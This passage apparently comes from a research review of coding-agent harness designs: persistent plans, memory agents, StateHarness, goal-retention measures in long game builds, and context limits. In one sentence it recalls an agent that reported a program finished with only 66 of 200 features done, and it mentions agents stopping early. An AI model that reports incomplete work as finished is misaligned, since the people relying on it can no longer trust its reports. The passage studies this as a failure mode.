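The contests also leave little room for the agent to redefine success, because each has a fixed scoring rule. The harness, though minimal, supplied this goal and prompted Malena to continue after each turn until time ran out, so the agent never had to decide whether the project was finished. Malena had a tool that showed the remaining time, and scores fell when the researchers removed it.

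A single long session costs more because its conversation keeps growing. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate $12.12 in model costs per run for Malena with GLM 5.2, about six times as much as for a harness that starts fresh conversations. That is still less than the $24–85 they estimate for 24 hours of hardware. They acknowledge that some of their uncertainty ranges are wide. They also acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others, although they fixed bugs in the other harnesses.

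### The same help for weaker and stronger models

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker and stronger models a written plan that the agent could update and that the harness showed it again at every turn. With weaker models, the plan kept the agent going long enough to attempt a change to the code, so it solved more tasks at a higher cost. With stronger models, the plan changed accuracy little but reduced cost, mainly because the agent did less redundant checking after editing the code.

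*Beyond the Model* (2026) compares a minimal harness with OpenCode, a fuller one, on bugs from real software projects. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The decline was less smooth in some model families.

In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta describe a helper they designed to counter "behavioral state decay", their term for when information that should guide an agent's next action stops doing so. Their example is an agent that notes a requirement and later breaks it while fixing an unrelated bug. The term is broader than state drift because it applies whether or not the requirement is still in the context window.

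Their system adds a second model, the memory agent, which reads the eight latest messages and keeps notes in three parts: its own view of progress, stable facts such as requirements, and a record of what the working agent has tried. At each step it updates the notes, then either sends the working agent a short reminder or sends nothing. In one simulated conversation with an airline, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the working agent accepted the claim and paid compensation. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the working agent to rely on the records.

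| Study and test | Added structure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, Zhang and colleagues, programming and command-line tasks | Persistent plan | More tasks solved, at higher cost | Similar accuracy, at lower cost |
| *Beyond the Model*, bug fixes | Fuller harness | Qwen3-Max: about 6 points | Qwen3.7-Max: 2.67 points |
| Wu and colleagues, 85 command-line tasks | Memory agent | Sonnet 4.5: 8.3 points | Opus 4.6: 2.4 points |
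| Wu and colleagues, 278 customer-service conversations | Memory agent | Sonnet 4.5: 6.8 points | Opus 4.6: 2.5 points |

These trials all test added structure within a single run of a task. A stronger model also fails less often, so added structure has fewer failures to prevent. If it prevents a third of failures, it raises a 40% success rate by 20 points but an 85% rate by only 5. The share of failures prevented is therefore a fairer measure than the gain in points.

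Measured by the share of failures prevented, Meta's memory agent still helped the stronger model less. It prevented about 13% of Sonnet 4.5's failures on the command-line tasks and 15% in the conversations, compared with 4% and 7% of Opus 4.6's. Opus's gains amount to two tasks and seven conversations, which could be due to chance.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much memory helped Sonnet, because the memory agent was always Opus 4.6, a stronger model. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues removed the notes but let Opus keep sending reminders. Sonnet then succeeded in 60.8% of the conversations, compared with 61.2% with the notes and 55.0% with no help, so most of the gain may have come from Opus's advice. The notes mattered more in the 50 airline conversations, where success was 78% with them and 62% without. Using a small model as the memory agent slightly lowered the working agent's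 results until the researchers trained it for the job.

### StateHarness with one strong model

Zou and colleagues compared StateHarness with plain Claude Code and, in two of their three tests, with LongHorizon-Harness. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the working model in every test, which isolates the effect of the harness but can't show whether that effect shrinks as models improve.

| Measure | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness | StateHarness |
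|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring chains completed | 29.4% | Not tested | 35.3% |
| Mean score, five long command-line tasks | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.576 |
| Bugs fixed, 37 chains | 35.1% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Previously passing tests broken, same chains | 16 | 47 | 23 |
| Average time, same chains | 300 seconds | 2,214 seconds | 383 seconds |
| Average recorded tokens, same chains | 24,900 | 208,000 | 35,300 |

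These percentages come from small numbers. The results for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) are consistent with 5 and 6 completed chains out of 17, so the whole improvement may be one chain. The bug-fixing results are consistent with 40 and 45 bugs out of 114. In one example, a single repair by Claude Code broke ten tests, so a few bad repairs can account for the difference between 16 and 23 broken tests.

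The follow-up checks on the refactoring tasks give a better idea of where the records helped. The agent usually made the requested change correctly with either system (94.6% of checks passed with Claude Code and 95.9% with StateHarness). But a change to one file often requires updates to others, and the pass rate for those updates rose from 87.0% with Claude Code to 95.4% with StateHarness. The gains were in documentation and in the lines that import code from other files, while checks on the places that call a changed function didn't improve.

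Nearly two fifths of the improvement on the five command-line tasks from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench came from one task, in which the agent had to write complete software libraries and test at least 90% of the branches in their code. Its first tests covered only 85.9%, so it recorded the gap and the largest untested areas, wrote more tests and reached 98.6%. A stored criterion ought to work this way, but in the data-compression trial, another of the five tasks, the same system recorded a shortfall and stopped.

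StateHarness took 28% longer than Claude Code on the bug-fixing chains and 38% longer on the refactoring tasks. The token counts understate its total token use because they leave out some of the extra sessions in which a model reviews the records when the agent seems stuck.

LongHorizon-Harness gives every subtask a fresh context. With Sonnet 5, it beat plain Claude Code on the command-line tasks but did worse on the bug-fixing chains, where it broke nearly three times as many tests and took seven times as long. Ma and colleagues had found large gains from the same design with Qwen 3.7-Plus. Model strength may not explain the difference, because the tasks were different and the developers of a rival system ran the Sonnet 5 comparison. But the result shows that dividing related work among fresh sessions can make a capable agent worse, even with a shared record.

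Every StateHarness run began with empty records. The bug-fixing experiment kept each chain in one session, and Zou and colleagues say it didn't test whether the records would help an agent in a separate session.

### Keeping to the goal in a long project

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer jobs. In each of its 108 tasks, an agent builds a browser game from an empty folder. A typical build takes several hours and between about 700 and 1,100 tool calls, and the harness compacts the context several times. If long work made agents forget the goal, that should show up in these builds.

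The researchers divided each build into four quarters and sampled about 8% of the agent's actions, such as editing a file or running a command. A language model then judged whether each action served the task, which they call goal retention, and whether it followed the agent's original plan. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's goal retention was 100% in every quarter, while its adherence to the plan fell from 100% in the first quarter to 91.4% in the last. Nearly all the work outside the plan still served the game, and it was usually part of additions approved after the agent wrote the plan.

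Kimi K3 had the lowest goal retention on large tasks, at 84.5% in the first quarter, but its retention rose to 96.2% in the last. Many of its lapses broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when the instructions asked only for a plan. One would not expect this pattern from gradual forgetting.

These agents had a lot of help remembering the goal. Each received a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words, including acceptance criteria, and wrote a detailed plan before writing any code. The execution stage also used a lasting progress record. The study therefore can't show whether an agent would keep to the goal without such structure, for example with only the salon owner's one-sentence request.

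The builds also did not restart the way a new session does, because the instructions kept each one in a single conversation thread. Some helper agents started with separate contexts, but each received a task from the plan, and the researchers excluded their actions from the published rates.

Goal retention also can't detect an agent that stops too early, because it counts only the actions the agent took. The agent in the earlier example, which reported the program finished with 66 of 200 features done, would score 100%.

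The quality of the games varied much more than goal retention did. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on automated tests of the games' rules (59.8 and 59.4 out of 100). But when people played the games without knowing which model had made each one, Astra's expected win rate against an average opponent was 69%, compared with 26% for Kimi. Bai and colleagues attribute this difference to how the agents checked their work. About 90% of the two GPT models' checks ran the whole game or its integrated parts, while 63.5% of Kimi's checks were code analysis and isolated tests that never displayed the game.

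That explanation is plausible, because a test of one function won't reveal a camera that points the wrong way. But live browser checks, a narrower category, made up only 8–11% of the GPT models' checks, compared with 17–21% for Kimi and GLM-5.3. The GPT models led in full builds and integrated tests, so the figures don't show that looking at the game in a browser more often helped. Both GPT models also ran in Codex, while the others ran in their own harnesses, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

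### Small windows, early submissions and uneven results

A harness can still make a large difference when the agent works under tight limits. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent to 20,480 tokens of context and 480 seconds per task. One version of the harness kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model, the second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Three other models also improved without any changes to the harness.

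That window is far smaller than those of most current models, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use. Fan, Zhang and colleagues tested windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and also found that managing the context helped less as the window grew. Most of the benefit came from preventing the conversation from overflowing and ending the run. They also let the agent recover old tool results that the harness had removed, but agents rarely did so and accuracy didn't improve. Both studies concern a single session, and a larger window would help a new session only if somebody put the earlier work into it.

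Recent models can also stop too early because of the harness. *AutoLab* (2026) describes trials in which four models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, had to keep making programs faster. With a minimal harness designed for small code edits, they tended to submit their work prematurely, so the researchers added a prompt telling them to persist. A stopping rule that suits a quick repair may not suit work that can always be improved. This problem, too, arose within a single session.

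For a strong model, the harness may matter more for consistency than for the best result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares three harnesses on 36 long research and development tasks, with three attempts at each. For Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, changing the harness moved the best score of the three attempts by at most 0.035. The average score varied more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi. A developer can run an agent three times and keep the best result, but the salon owner probably runs it once, so the average is a better guide to what she would get.

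### Memory between separate attempts

Studies in which an agent carries notes from one attempt to the next come closer to the problem of fresh sessions, but the extra attempts can account for the improvement. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a trial in which an agent with an evolving memory solved 53 of 87 command-line tasks within four attempts, 26.4 percentage points more than an agent with one attempt. An agent that retried with its original memory gained just as much from the extra attempts. With four attempts each, the agent with the evolving memory was ahead by only 2.3 points. It solved seven tasks that the other agent failed and failed five that the other solved, a difference that chance could easily explain.

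Martin makes a more favourable case for lasting memory, based on Claude's attempts at a Pokémon game. An agent without memory made little progress. One with memory saved a wrong note about its location and fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs that used the uncorrected notes. After Anthropic's "dreaming" process corrected the note, the agent avoided the trapdoor. This is one anecdote, but it did involve carrying information between attempts.

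He also reports that newer models write better notes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 recorded minor tactical details, while a later model recorded reusable strategies. In his experience, agents do worse when developers specify in detail what kinds of memory to save, so he recommends letting the model organise its own notes. He gives no figures for this comparison. His advice applies to how an agent stores what it has learned, and he still recommends a separate verifier for the finished work.
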